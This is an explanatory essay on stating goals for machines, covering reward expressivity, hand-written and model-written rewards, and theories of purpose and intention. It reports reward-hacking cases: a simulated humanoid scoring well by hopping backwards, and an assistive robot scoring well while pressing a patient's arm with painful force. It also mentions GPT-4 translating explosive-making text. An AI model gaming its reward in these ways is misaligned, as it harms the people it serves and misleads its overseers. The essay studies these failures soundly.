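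The shopkeeper's rule about sinks breaks the fifth axiom. She wants the robot to use the same sink the second time as it did the first, so changing the first step reverses her preference about the second. Multiplying a preference by a factor between 0 and 1 can't reverse it. Keeping a promise, taking turns and returning a favour are similar, since what a person should do next depends on what she or someone else did earlier.

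Other goals violate the older axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that writing a reward function means accepting the completeness axiom, and so giving up the idea that some values can't be compared.

Limits on averages violate independence. Suppose the shopkeeper wants the highest profit she can make while wasting no more than two crates a day on average. Plan A earns 5 and wastes two crates, while plan B earns 10 but wastes four, so she prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and wastes nothing. If a coin toss decides each morning between A and C, she earns 2.5 and wastes one crate on average. A toss between B and C earns 5 and wastes two, which is within the limit, so she now prefers the toss that includes B. Bowling and colleagues give an example that works the same way.

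One reply to the objection that people are irrational is that someone can pursue a consistent goal badly. This accounts for slips and biases, but it doesn't help with incomparable values or a limit on waste, because in those cases the goal itself breaks the axiom.

### Several aims, caution and keeping options open

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three common types of task. It requires a reward to rank all policies correctly and keeps the discount fixed.

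Skalse and Abate prove that when a machine has several objectives, each with its own reward, a single reward can replace them only if it is a weighted sum of those rewards. That rules out many natural ways of combining objectives. Suppose a customer scores fruit on taste and on how well it keeps, giving a mango 10 and 0, an apple 0 and 10, and a pear 4 and 4. If the customer judges each fruit by its worse score, the pear comes first. But if taste has weight *w* and keeping has weight 1 − *w*, the mango gets 10*w*, the apple 10(1 − *w*) and the pear 4. Either the mango or the apple always gets at least 5, so no weighting puts the pear first. "Safety first, then speed" has no exact reward either, except in degenerate cases. An engineer can approximate it by giving safety a very large weight, but Skalse and Abate leave open how much such approximations can lose in general.

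Risk aversion causes a different problem. A cautious person may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a utility function that flattens out as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all possible histories in the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, then the total under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the total under the other. So no new reward can have a total that flattens out as the old total grows. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much one has already earned, but a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that ignores past earnings.

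At least one standard form of caution becomes expressible as a reward when the discount can vary instead of staying fixed. If steps earn non-negative rewards *r* that add up to *G* without discounting, the cautious utility 1 − e^(−α*G*) fits the equation of Bowling and colleagues exactly, with a reward of 1 − e^(−α*r*) and a discount of e^(−α*r*) at each step.

Their third type of task concerns what is possible as well as what happens. "Always be able to get back to the charging dock" tells the robot to keep the option of returning, whether or not it uses it. In any one shop, an engineer can write a reward for this by listing every position from which the robot can't return, such as behind a cold-room door that locks itself. If someone moves the door, the list is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses such a task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend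 on the environment. People give instructions like this when they don't know what the machine will encounter, and a list is least useful then.

All this concerns rankings of policies. A reward can make one particular policy optimal by giving 1 whenever the robot does what the policy says and 0 otherwise, and Skalse and Abate accept that a reward exists for any fixed policy that doesn't act at random. But to write that reward, the engineer must already know what the robot should do in every state, which is what she wanted it to learn. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones sensibly.

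### Adding memory

The rule about sinks becomes easy to express if the robot remembers which side it last used. A *reward machine* provides this memory. It has a small set of internal states, a rule for moving between them as events happen, and a reward function for each move. For the sinks it needs three states: no sink used yet, left used last and right used last. It gives a point whenever the robot uses the same side as before. "Always left" and "always right" then receive a point at every bench after the first, and the mixed policies receive nothing.

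Adding internal states makes the learning problem larger, because the robot has to learn what to do for each combination of shop state and internal state. In this example, 100 shop states become up to 300 combinations. Ordinary learning algorithms still work. A goal that requires counting up to 20 washed crates would need 21 internal states, and with several such counters, the numbers of internal states would multiply.

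In *linear temporal logic*, a goal is a formula that is true or false of a whole history. The logic adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so the rule about sinks becomes "always left or always right". This formula is short and easy to check against what the shopkeeper said. To train a robot on the formula, engineers usually convert it into a machine with internal states, which can be far larger than the formula.

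In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. Reward machines can express every ranking that Markov rewards can, but reward machines and temporal logic can each express rankings that the other can't.

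A formula in temporal logic is either true or false, so it can't strictly rank three definite outcomes. The shopkeeper prefers good fruit to an empty bench and an empty bench to mouldy fruit, but a formula would have to rank two of these equally. Temporal logic describes only what actually happens, so it also can't express the instruction about the charging dock.

Temporal logic can, however, express absolute requirements, such as "never leave the cold-room door open", which a reward machine with discounting can only approximate. A robot with a 0.1% chance of leaving the door open each day has a 69% chance of getting through a year without doing so, but if it runs forever it will almost certainly fail at some point. The formula therefore scores it 0, the same as a robot that fails every day, and gives a robot that never fails 1. A robot that learns by small improvements gets no credit until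 it is perfect. With a reward machine, a small change in policy changes the score only slightly, so the robot can tell when it is improving.

Averaging rewards over an unlimited future has the opposite weakness, because anything that happens only at the start has no effect on the average. A robot that smashes the window on its first day and behaves well from then on still gets a perfect average.

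More expressive methods exist, but they quickly become unmanageable. One combines several reward functions however the designer likes, and it may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state to reach its full expressive power. With ten states and four actions, that is 400 of them. A direct ranking of policies can express anything by definition, but the same environment has over a million policies to rank, even counting only deterministic ones. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody could optimise the most expressive methods in general, though they didn't measure how much computation any of them needs.

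### Goals as short programs

People's own goals often involve sequences and conditions. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people online to explore a simulated child's bedroom and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated 98 of the games by hand into short programs. In a typical throwing game, the program checks that the player holds a ball, then that the ball is moving and no longer held, and then that it has come to rest in the bin. A scoring rule counts how often this sequence occurs. An interpreter turns the program into something like a reward machine, which reads a recording of play and gives a score.

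Five of the 126 structures found in the games, including "the player holds an object at some point", made up almost half of all occurrences, while half of the structures appeared only once. One player wanted to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A program can express this whole goal by combining familiar structures, and a reader can see what each one is for.

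Davidson and colleagues also built a system that invents new games. When 100 people rated the games, those similar in type to human-made games were statistically indistinguishable from them on all seven measures, including fun and creativity. More unusual games were rated less fun to play and less human-like.

This is good evidence that programs suit playful goals with clear rules. The researchers had asked for games that could be scored, and they excluded six that were unclear or incomplete. They admit that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. They used the programs to score recorded play and left training machines on them to others, so the study doesn't show how hard that would be. If the interpreter has to track many objects and partly finished throws, the learning problem will presumably grow as it does with reward machines.

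### How well people write rewards by hand

Even when a suitable reward exists, people often fail to find it. They usually work by trial and error, writing a reward, training a machine on it, watching what it does and adjusting the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams who described how they designed their rewards had worked this way. Only one of ten papers on self-driving fully described its reward and the rest of the problem set-up, so readers would have had trouble spotting mistakes in the other nine.

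Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts doing this in a controlled study and found two recurring faults. The experts tuned their rewards to suit one learning algorithm, and such rewards may not suit another. They also tended to reward each action in each state by how good it seemed on its own, although the machine maximises total reward. The rule that gave one point per rotten item, and so rewarded letting fruit spoil, is an example of the second fault.

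The clearest numbers come from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026). Eleven practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. The reward's components were already chosen, and the practitioners could watch 15 pairs of clips, each marked with an expert's preference. Five practitioners saw only the total that their reward gave each clip. The other six also saw the alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences. An earlier study had tested the coefficient on a simpler task, choosing between two finished rewards.

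Participants adjusted their weights about 50 times on average without the coefficient and 44 times with it. Machines trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for the second group. The standard error in the first group was also 20 percentage points, which with five people is possible only if one reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. With so few participants, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Still, it is striking that most of the unaided participants failed, because they were specialists and the task was simple to state.

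Language models now do much of the work of writing rewards. In the systems compared by *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a model writes several reward functions as code, trains a machine on each, and revises the best one after seeing the results. According to the paper, such rewards typically far surpass those written by people. But individual attempts still vary widely. In one round of a button-pressing task, eight rewards from the same model produced success rates from 0% to 89%.

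Success here usually means a high score on the benchmark's own reward, which can also be faulty. Of 67 policies trained to control a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two researchers who rated them judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place and scored about as well. Ratings from two members of the research team are limited evidence, but few people would call hopping backwards a good way to walk.

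Asking someone to watch the result doesn't always help. Human ratings of whether a machine had completed its task correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 for simple manipulation, but at only 0.36 for robots assisting patients. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, so a person or a model judging from the video could easily have approved.

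## What makes something the purpose of an action?

The robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm scored well because its reward left out what scratching an itch is for. Most people could easily say what it is for, but it is harder to say in general what makes one result of an action its purpose and another a by-product. Some accounts base the distinction on how an agent behaves, and others on how it reasons or on what it would have done if things had been different.

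### Steering towards a goal

In a 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at behaviour. They called it purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has such a goal. A clock was designed for a purpose, but its behaviour isn't purposeful because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to wartime work on a device for predicting the paths of enemy aircraft.

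The torpedo works by *negative feedback*. It detects how far off course it is and turns to reduce the error. If it turns too sharply, it overshoots, corrects too far the other way and swings ever more widely until it misses. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. The torpedo's present error is enough to turn its rudder, so their account also answered the old objection that explaining things by their goals requires a future event to cause a present one.

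In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definitions were far too broad. Under them, any change in a thing relative to its surroundings is behaviour, so a motionless object behaves if other things move around it. The definitions also leave "correlation" undefined, and Taylor took it in its ordinary sense of a mutual relation. On that reading, a stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall has reached a goal.

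The definition also seems to exclude some purposeful actions. A shopkeeper may search her storeroom for a crate that the supplier never delivered. Her search has a purpose, but she can't reach a correlation with a crate that isn't there. The philosopher Israel Scheffler later discussed this as the problem of the missing goal-object.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), replied that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism is steering. It makes little difference to someone predicting the car's path. But Nahas (2025) notes in *Organisms as Agents* that Rosenblueth and Wiener also widened the definition to include passive movements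 such as a compass needle's. This makes Taylor's complaint harder to answer. Nahas argues that a goal must belong to some agent, which a torpedo is not. If he is right, the torpedo's goal is really the navy's and a fruit robot's purpose is the shopkeeper's.

### Disturbing the result

Feedback does suggest a practical test. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) collects papers by William Powers, who developed *perceptual control theory*. The theory holds that people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to a reference level. To find out what an agent is controlling, an observer guesses at a quantity, works out how much a disturbance would change it if nobody intervened, and then applies the disturbance. If the quantity hardly moves because the agent's actions cancel the disturbance, the observer keeps the guess. The observer can also check the guess by blocking the agent's view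 of the quantity, which should make the control fail if the guess is right.

In a standard demonstration, two people hold the ends of two rubber bands knotted together, and one of them has privately decided to keep the knot over a mark on the table. Whenever the other pulls, she pulls the opposite way. Someone who watched only her hands would think she was copying her partner, but her purpose is visible in the knot, which barely moves.

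The test can distinguish between purposes that are normally achieved together. If a robot bins every mouldy peach the shopkeeper puts in front of it, it might be keeping the bench free of mould or keeping mould out of its camera image. To find out which, she can hide a mouldy peach behind the melons on the bench. If the robot never looks there, it was probably only keeping its image clean.

This test works best for things an agent keeps steady, and less well for something done once, such as proposing marriage. A thermostat also passes it. The test identifies the quantity an agent controls but not why the agent controls it, since the woman with the rubber band may be enjoying herself or earning five dollars. Powers's theory addresses this with a hierarchy in which higher levels of control set the reference levels for lower ones. With people, asking them is a quicker way to find the higher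 levels.

### Asking why

In her book *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her main example, someone has contaminated the source of a house's water. A man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill the house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. These are descriptions of one action, and each answer to "why?" gives the purpose of the action as previously described. The man may also know that the pump clicks, but the clicking isn't a purpose of his action because it doesn't answer "why?" at any step.

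The chain of "why?" questions ends when an answer shows what the agent sees as good about the thing he wants. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud but can't say what is desirable about having one, we don't yet understand him.

Anscombe also considers a man who knows the water he is pumping is poisoned but says he only wanted his pay and did his usual job. By her criteria, he doesn't poison the household intentionally, though he knows he is doing it. But his saying so isn't enough, because his answer is believable only if pumping really is his usual job.

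The shopkeeper's purposes form a chain, from binning a peach up to keeping the shop open, and a machine working for her needs a purpose from the right part of it. "Bin the peach" is too specific to help with medlars, while "keep the shop open" is so general that it might justify replacing the fruit with lottery tickets.

People's answers to "why?" can also be wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

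### Intentions and plans

Many philosophers used to think that acting with an intention was just acting on a suitable desire and belief. The shopkeeper wants a clear bench and believes that binning the peach will clear it. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this account leaves out commitment. Suppose she can drive to the market over a bridge or through a tunnel, and both routes are equally good. Her desires and beliefs give her no reason to prefer either, but once she settles on the bridge, she starts planning around it. She looks for change for the toll and stops considering errands on the tunnel side.

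Bratman uses two bomber pilots to show that an intended result shapes a person's planning in ways that a merely foreseen one does not. Both plan to bomb a munitions factory beside a school, and both know the children will die. One wants to kill the children to break the enemy's morale, while the other wants only to destroy the factory. The first has to work out how to kill the children. He would also reject an otherwise useful troop movement if it would make the enemy evacuate the school, and he would change his target if the children moved. The second pilot doesn't plan around killing the children in any of these ways.

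This gives an observer more to look for than a single action does. It doesn't excuse the second pilot, since what he intended and what he is to blame for are separate questions.

### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson argued that deliberation must also make ends more specific, because they are often too vague to guide the choice of means. A doctor has to work out what would count as healing a particular patient before choosing a treatment.

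Richardson gave conditions for one statement of an end to be a *specification* of another. Anything that satisfies the new statement must also satisfy the old one. The new statement must also add detail, such as when, where, how or for whom, and that detail must be relevant to the original end.

The shopkeeper wants the bench to hold fruit that is safe to buy. She hasn't said whether "safe" covers a toddler who might choke on a whole grape, or whether it assumes that people wash their fruit. A peach may be safe to eat at the bus stop and mouldy by Saturday. Another may look sound but have spent the night touching a mouldy one. She might settle on this:

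*At opening time and every hour after that, no fruit on the bench shows mould or has touched fruit that does, and all of it will keep until tomorrow evening.*

This adds relevant detail. "No customer has complained" would fail the first condition, because a bench can draw no complaints and still make people ill. "Arranged by colour" would fail the relevance condition. Strictly, her version also fails the first condition, since a clean-looking melon can carry salmonella, so she would need to say where the melons come from.

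More than one specification may pass. Richardson argues that the best one fits most coherently with the person's other ends. If hourly checks leave the shopkeeper no time to serve customers, she has a reason to revise the checks or reconsider how much risk she accepts. But several specifications may fit equally well, and a lazy shopkeeper could find a coherent set of ends that suits her laziness. A machine that fills in the details for her therefore makes some of her judgements, even if it never changes the words "safe to buy".

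### Would she have done it anyway?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposed a way to calculate whether an agent intended an outcome or only foresaw it, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revised it. The basic idea is that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for her had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

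In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him, the fire costs him 2, and he would pay 1 to spare the car. Burning the garage is then worth 7 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

- **Assure the payout.** If Bob gets the money whatever he does, leaving the garage alone is worth 10, which beats 7. He intended the payout.
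- **Assure the car's destruction.** If the car is lost whatever he does, leaving the garage alone is worth −1, which is still less than 7. He would light the fire anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

In general, let *a* be the action the agent chose, *a*′ an alternative, *U* her utility and *O* the outcome. She intended *O* if

E[*U* given *a*] ≤ E[*U* given *a*′, with *O* fixed as *a* would have made it].

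The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. In law, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money may also count as indirectly intending the passengers' deaths, even if he would have preferred them to survive.

Alice might give to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax bill, even though none of these alone would be enough to make her give. Both definitions therefore require a set of outcomes that together meet the condition, with no smaller part of the set meeting it. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, is excluded because it makes no difference to her decision.

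Which outcomes count as intended can depend on which alternatives are included in the test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally, at 1 each. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each costs 1 to run. He chooses programme 1, which is worth 8. If the 5 schools were assured, he would switch to programme 2, which would then be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so by this test he intended only the schools, which seems wrong. If the only alternative is to do nothing, that would be worth 5 with the schools assured, 4 with the clinics assured and 9 with both assured. Only the last exceeds 8, so by the same test he intended both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore make the set of alternatives part of the definition, and suggest including the default action or whatever society regards as the moral choice.

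### Where the counterfactual test goes wrong

Even with sensible alternatives, the test can miss an obvious purpose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies for an exam. Studying lowers her utility by 1, but it brings good grades, which add 10, and the grades bring a job, which adds another 10, for a total of 19. Intuitively, she intends to get both the grades and the job. But if the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job without studying, for a total of 20. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to make not studying better, so the requirement for the smallest set of outcomes excludes the job. Ward and colleagues keep that requirement, so their definition also appears to exclude the job wrongly.

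The model gives the right answer about the student if the modeller adds her sense of accomplishment as a separate outcome and treats it as what she values in the grades. The choice of outcomes also matters in the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will hit one man. In the *loop* version, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits him. If the model lists "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" separately, the person who pulls the lever intended the first but not the second. If it treats them as one event, that person intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is appropriate when the person can't even imagine hitting him without killing him. As with Anscombe's pump, the purpose depends on the description, and the calculation can only compare descriptions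 that somebody has put into the model.

Ward and colleagues found a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which treats the best outcome the agent thinks possible as the intended one. Suppose a system recommends videos to maximise viewing time. It gets its best possible score when a viewer happens to fall asleep with the app running, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. The definition wrongly implies that the system intends people to "watch" while asleep and doesn't intend them to watch while awake. Ward and colleagues' version applies the test separately to different circumstances, so an outcome counts as intended only where the agent's choice makes a difference to it.

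They also propose a way to test for intention without knowing an agent's utilities: the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes course. This is almost the reverse of Powers's test, in which the observer pushes the outcome away and looks for resistance. The agent that learned to run to the coin's usual place fails the new test. It kept running when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course.

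With language models, it can be hard to assure an outcome without changing anything else. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra sentence may have made it clearer to the model what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Newer models may respond differently, but an experimenter would still have to rule out such side effects of the wording. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural test attributes intentions to a very broad range of systems. Even a thermostat would pass, since it turns off the boiler when something else heats the room. They think the test suits a system better the more closely it resembles a rational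 agent.

### Acting as part of a plan

An auditor often has to decide whether an action was for a particular purpose. US health privacy law, for example, allows hospital staff to use patients' records for treatment but not for gossip. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if and only if it belongs to a plan for satisfying that purpose as well as possible. The paper models the situation as a Markov decision process whose reward measures how well each action serves the purpose. This leaves open whether a purpose is just another kind of preference.

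In the main example, a doctor takes an X-ray and sends it to his own private practice for analysis. The X-ray gives an immediate diagnosis 90% of the time. When it doesn't, the practice's test finds one 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12, and the discount factor γ is, say, 0.9.

If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12, and sending the X-ray away first reduces that to 10.8. The best plan for treatment therefore does not include sending it, and the auditor can conclude that the doctor broke the rule. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.8 × 10.8 = 8.64 and stopping is worth nothing, so sending it fits the purpose of treatment.

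The best plan may also contain useless actions that don't make it worse, such as sending the record after the diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues exclude these by requiring that a plan contain no redundant steps. This requirement is weaker than requiring every step to be necessary. If the doctor could reach a diagnosis through either a specialist or an MRI scan, neither is necessary, but whichever he chooses is still for the purpose of diagnosis.

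A doctor who wanted only the fee would also have sent the unclear X-ray, so the auditor can almost never prove that an action was for treatment, though the auditor can sometimes prove that it was not. Records of many patients would expose a doctor who also sent clear X-rays, but not one who was careful to send only unclear ones.

To check the definition against ordinary usage, Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people about a hospital that may share records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient, 97% of the 187 participants whose answers they used said that the case worker had obeyed the rule if the treatment succeeded, and 95% said so if it failed. When the case worker's only aim was to cut costs but the specialist cured the patient anyway, 71% said that the case worker had disobeyed the rule and 24% said that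 the case worker had obeyed it.

Most people therefore seem to judge purpose by the plan, although a minority go by the result. The descriptions stated the case worker's plan outright, which may have encouraged participants to think about planning. They also gave the case worker a "sole goal", so the survey doesn't show what people think about mixed motives. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), an earlier report by the same researchers, says that most people under audit have several purposes, and that it can be hard to tell which of them a given action serves.

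The definition can also produce usable rules. Tschantz and colleagues asked when a doctor may read the stored record of someone who might become a patient, when the doctor could study general medicine instead. If the doctor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing each patient, the doctor could read a record only if doing so would improve that patient's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. A hospital could reasonably forbid reading a record unless the patient is much more likely than average to come in.

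These calculations assume a perfect planner. A tired doctor who misreads a clear X-ray and so sends it away is still trying to treat the patient, but the audit would find that he wasn't. Tschantz and colleagues accept that their model holds people to an unrealistically high standard and say it needs a better account of how people plan.

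## How can a human purpose be turned into goals for a robot?

A robot given a purpose, such as keeping safe fruit on the bench, has to work out which states of this particular shop would fulfil it. This is the reverse of an auditor's task, which is to infer the purpose of an action. The *purpose framework* of Baldassarre and colleagues is a formal account of the step from a purpose to the states that fulfil it.

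Baldassarre and his co-authors want to give *open-ended learning* robots a purpose that limits what they explore but leaves them to find their own tasks within those limits. These robots practise on their own before anyone gives them a task, seeking out whatever is new or surprising, or whatever they are getting better at. In a laboratory with a few objects, a robot that explores everything will probably learn what its user later asks for. A shop or a house offers far more to explore, so the robot can spend its time on skills nobody needs. It may also search a customer's bag, break something fragile or enter a room it should stay out of.

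### Needs, missions and domains

The framework has three levels. The top level is the human's purposes, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The middle level is the robot's purposes, which should match the human's. The bottom level is the *domain*, which consists of the robot's surroundings and body. Goals depend on the domain, so sorting fruit might mean putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. A smaller gripper can also change the robot's goals, because the body is part of the domain.

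A robot purpose is a *need* if the designer builds it in and a *mission* if the robot learns it later. Keeping the battery charged is the standard example of a need. Designers can also build in curiosity by giving the robot utility for whatever reduces its uncertainty about the world. Safety rules can be needs too, often with high priority. Some needs exist only as part of the program, such as a reflex for avoiding obstacles. A designer can also build in a need to find out what users want by talking to them, which leads the robot to acquire missions.

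The shopkeeper can give the robot a mission by describing what she wants or by demonstrating it. The robot can also create missions that help with the purposes it already has. If the charger is in the next room, for example, it may set out to learn how to open doors.

Psychologists use the word "purpose" for something that a person adopts as her own and that gives her life direction. In this framework, however, all of the robot's purposes come from its designers and users.

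### From a purpose to states of the shop

When the shopkeeper looks at the bench, what she sees is an *observation*. The framework assumes that she turns it into a more abstract description, an *encoding*, and judges that. Her encoding of the bench might be two numbers, the count of unsafe items and the count of safe ones. Let *f* be the map from her observations to her encodings, and *u* the utility function she applies to the encodings. Her purpose is the set of encodings whose utility is not zero:

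*P* = {*e* : *u*(*e*) ≠ 0}.

Suppose she gives a utility of 1 to any bench with no unsafe items and at least one safe item, and 0 to every other bench. Her purpose then contains (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on, but not (2, 5).

Her goal in a particular shop is the set of observations that lead to one of these encodings:

*G* = {*o* : *f*(*o*) is in *P*}.

Each observation has the same utility as its encoding. Going back one more step, from observations to physical states, gives the *state-goal*, the set of physical states that would look that way to her. In the peach shop on Monday, this set includes the state where the two mouldy peaches are in the bin and the rest are where they were.

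Finding these states is called *grounding*. The map *f* is the same in every domain, so it has to classify a soft brown peach as unsafe and a soft brown medlar as safe. The purpose can be short and general only because the map already contains this knowledge about fruit.

The robot has observations of its own, such as camera images, and its own encodings, such as a list of each item's kind, colour and firmness. An *alignment function* *a* translates each robot encoding into a human one. The robot's mission is the set of its encodings that translate into the human's purpose, and it takes its utilities from there:

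*M* = {*m* : *a*(*m*) is in *P*}, with *u*_robot(*m*) = *u*_human(*a*(*m*)).

If the robot encodes a bench as "two soft peaches, five firm peaches", the function turns that encoding into (2, 5), which has no utility, so the bench is not part of the mission. A bench encoded as "five firm peaches" becomes (0, 5) and is part of the mission.

A human and a robot are in *triangular alignment* when their state-goals coincide. This requires a good alignment function, and the two must also perceive the same things. If a peach is mouldy only on its underside, the camera shows a sound peach, so the robot's state-goal includes a bench that the shopkeeper would reject as soon as she turned the peach over.

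### Passing on the purpose and learning the skill

Baldassarre and colleagues divide the remaining work into four sub-problems. Someone has to give the robot the human's purpose, and the robot has to ground it in a domain, acquire the skill to reach its goals, and choose between competing purposes. The researchers suggest strategies for each sub-problem, most of them only in outline.

They describe three ways to give the robot a human purpose. A designer can build it in as a need, if she knows in advance what users will want. A user can state it in language, which both she and the robot can use to describe almost anything, but the robot may connect the words to different things than she does. Or the robot can infer it from examples of satisfactory states, including states it has found by itself and shown to her for approval. Examples take up the user's time, and the robot has to generalise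 from a few of them. If the examples are three cleared benches with only firm peaches left on them, the robot can't tell from these whether the user wants "nothing unsafe" or "nothing soft".

How much the robot must learn depends on what the user wants. Sometimes she needs it to reliably reach only one state that fulfils the purpose, and sometimes she wants it to be able to reach all of them because she will choose among them later. Suppose there are four acceptable ways to lay out the bench, and the robot succeeds at them 100%, 100%, 60% and 20% of the time. It scores 100%, its best result, if the user needs only one layout, and 70%, the average, if she wants all four.

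In both cases the score covers only the robot's own goals, so it can't show that the robot understood the purpose too narrowly. A robot that had learned about only the first two layouts would get 100% from both users.

To ground a purpose, the robot might recognise the objects in view, pick out those the purpose concerns and generate arrangements that would fulfil it. It can then train itself with a *pseudo-reward*, which is 1 when its observation belongs to the goal and 0 otherwise. This reward provides no guidance until the robot first succeeds, so the framework also allows the robot to learn from an estimate of how close it is to fulfilling the purpose.

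### The battery and the sleeping human

The framework's worked example is about competing purposes. A robot has a built-in need to recharge and a mission from its user to be near a smiling human during the day. Each purpose *i* has a priority π*ᵢ*, and the robot adds up the weighted utilities:

*U* = π_visit × *u*_visit + π_energy × *u*_energy.

At first the user gives visiting a priority of 10, and the designer has fixed the priority of charging at 2. The robot visits people all day and risks running out of power. At night a visit has no utility, so the robot goes to the charger, but nothing stops it from disturbing a sleeping person on the way. The user then lowers the priority of visiting to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. Now the robot recharges during the day when it needs to, and it keeps away from people at night.

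This behaviour depends on the utility of a visit as well as on the priorities. If the human and the charger are in different places, the robot can earn only one of the two terms at a time. With priorities of 10 and 2, it charges only if charging has more than 5 times the utility of a visit. With 5 and 2, the threshold is 2.5 times. Suppose the utility of charging is at most 1, when the battery is nearly empty. If a visit also has a utility of 1, the robot never charges during the day under either setting. If a visit has a utility of 0.1, the robot charges in time under both. The two settings lead to the different behaviours described only if a visit's utility is between 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.3, for instance, visiting scores 3 under the first setting and charging at most 2. Under the second, visiting scores 1.5, so the robot goes to charge once the utility of charging exceeds 0.75.

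The user therefore has to know how her scale for visits compares with the designer's scale for battery charge. The two scales share no common unit, and a person whose values are incomparable could not say how to convert one into the other.

Baldassarre and colleagues recommend settling conflicts by changing priorities and leaving utilities alone, because changing utilities could distort how the robot ranks outcomes within one purpose. This is sensible, but the effect of a priority still depends on the scale of the utilities. Halving all of a purpose's utilities changes the robot's behaviour in the same way as cutting its priority from 10 to 5. A user who sets a priority without seeing the utilities therefore can't tell how much weight she is giving the purpose.

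For purposes that the robot can't pursue together, they also suggest choosing at random, with the chance of pursuing purpose *i* proportional to exp(β × π*ᵢ* × *uᵢ*). If β and both utilities are 1, the robot chooses to charge about once in 3,000 decisions when the other purpose has priority 10 and charging has priority 2, and about once in 21 when the priorities are 5 and 2. Doubling 5 and 2 to 10 and 4 keeps the ratio the same but lowers the chance of charging to about once in 400. The same doubling would make no difference in the weighted sum, so a designer who switches between the two rules can't assume that the same priorities will produce the same behaviour.

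A third option is a strict hierarchy, in which the robot must meet its safety goal before pursuing any other. This avoids having to set a trade-off between safety and other goals, but even a trivial gain in safety then outranks any amount of useful work, unless someone decides how much safety is enough.

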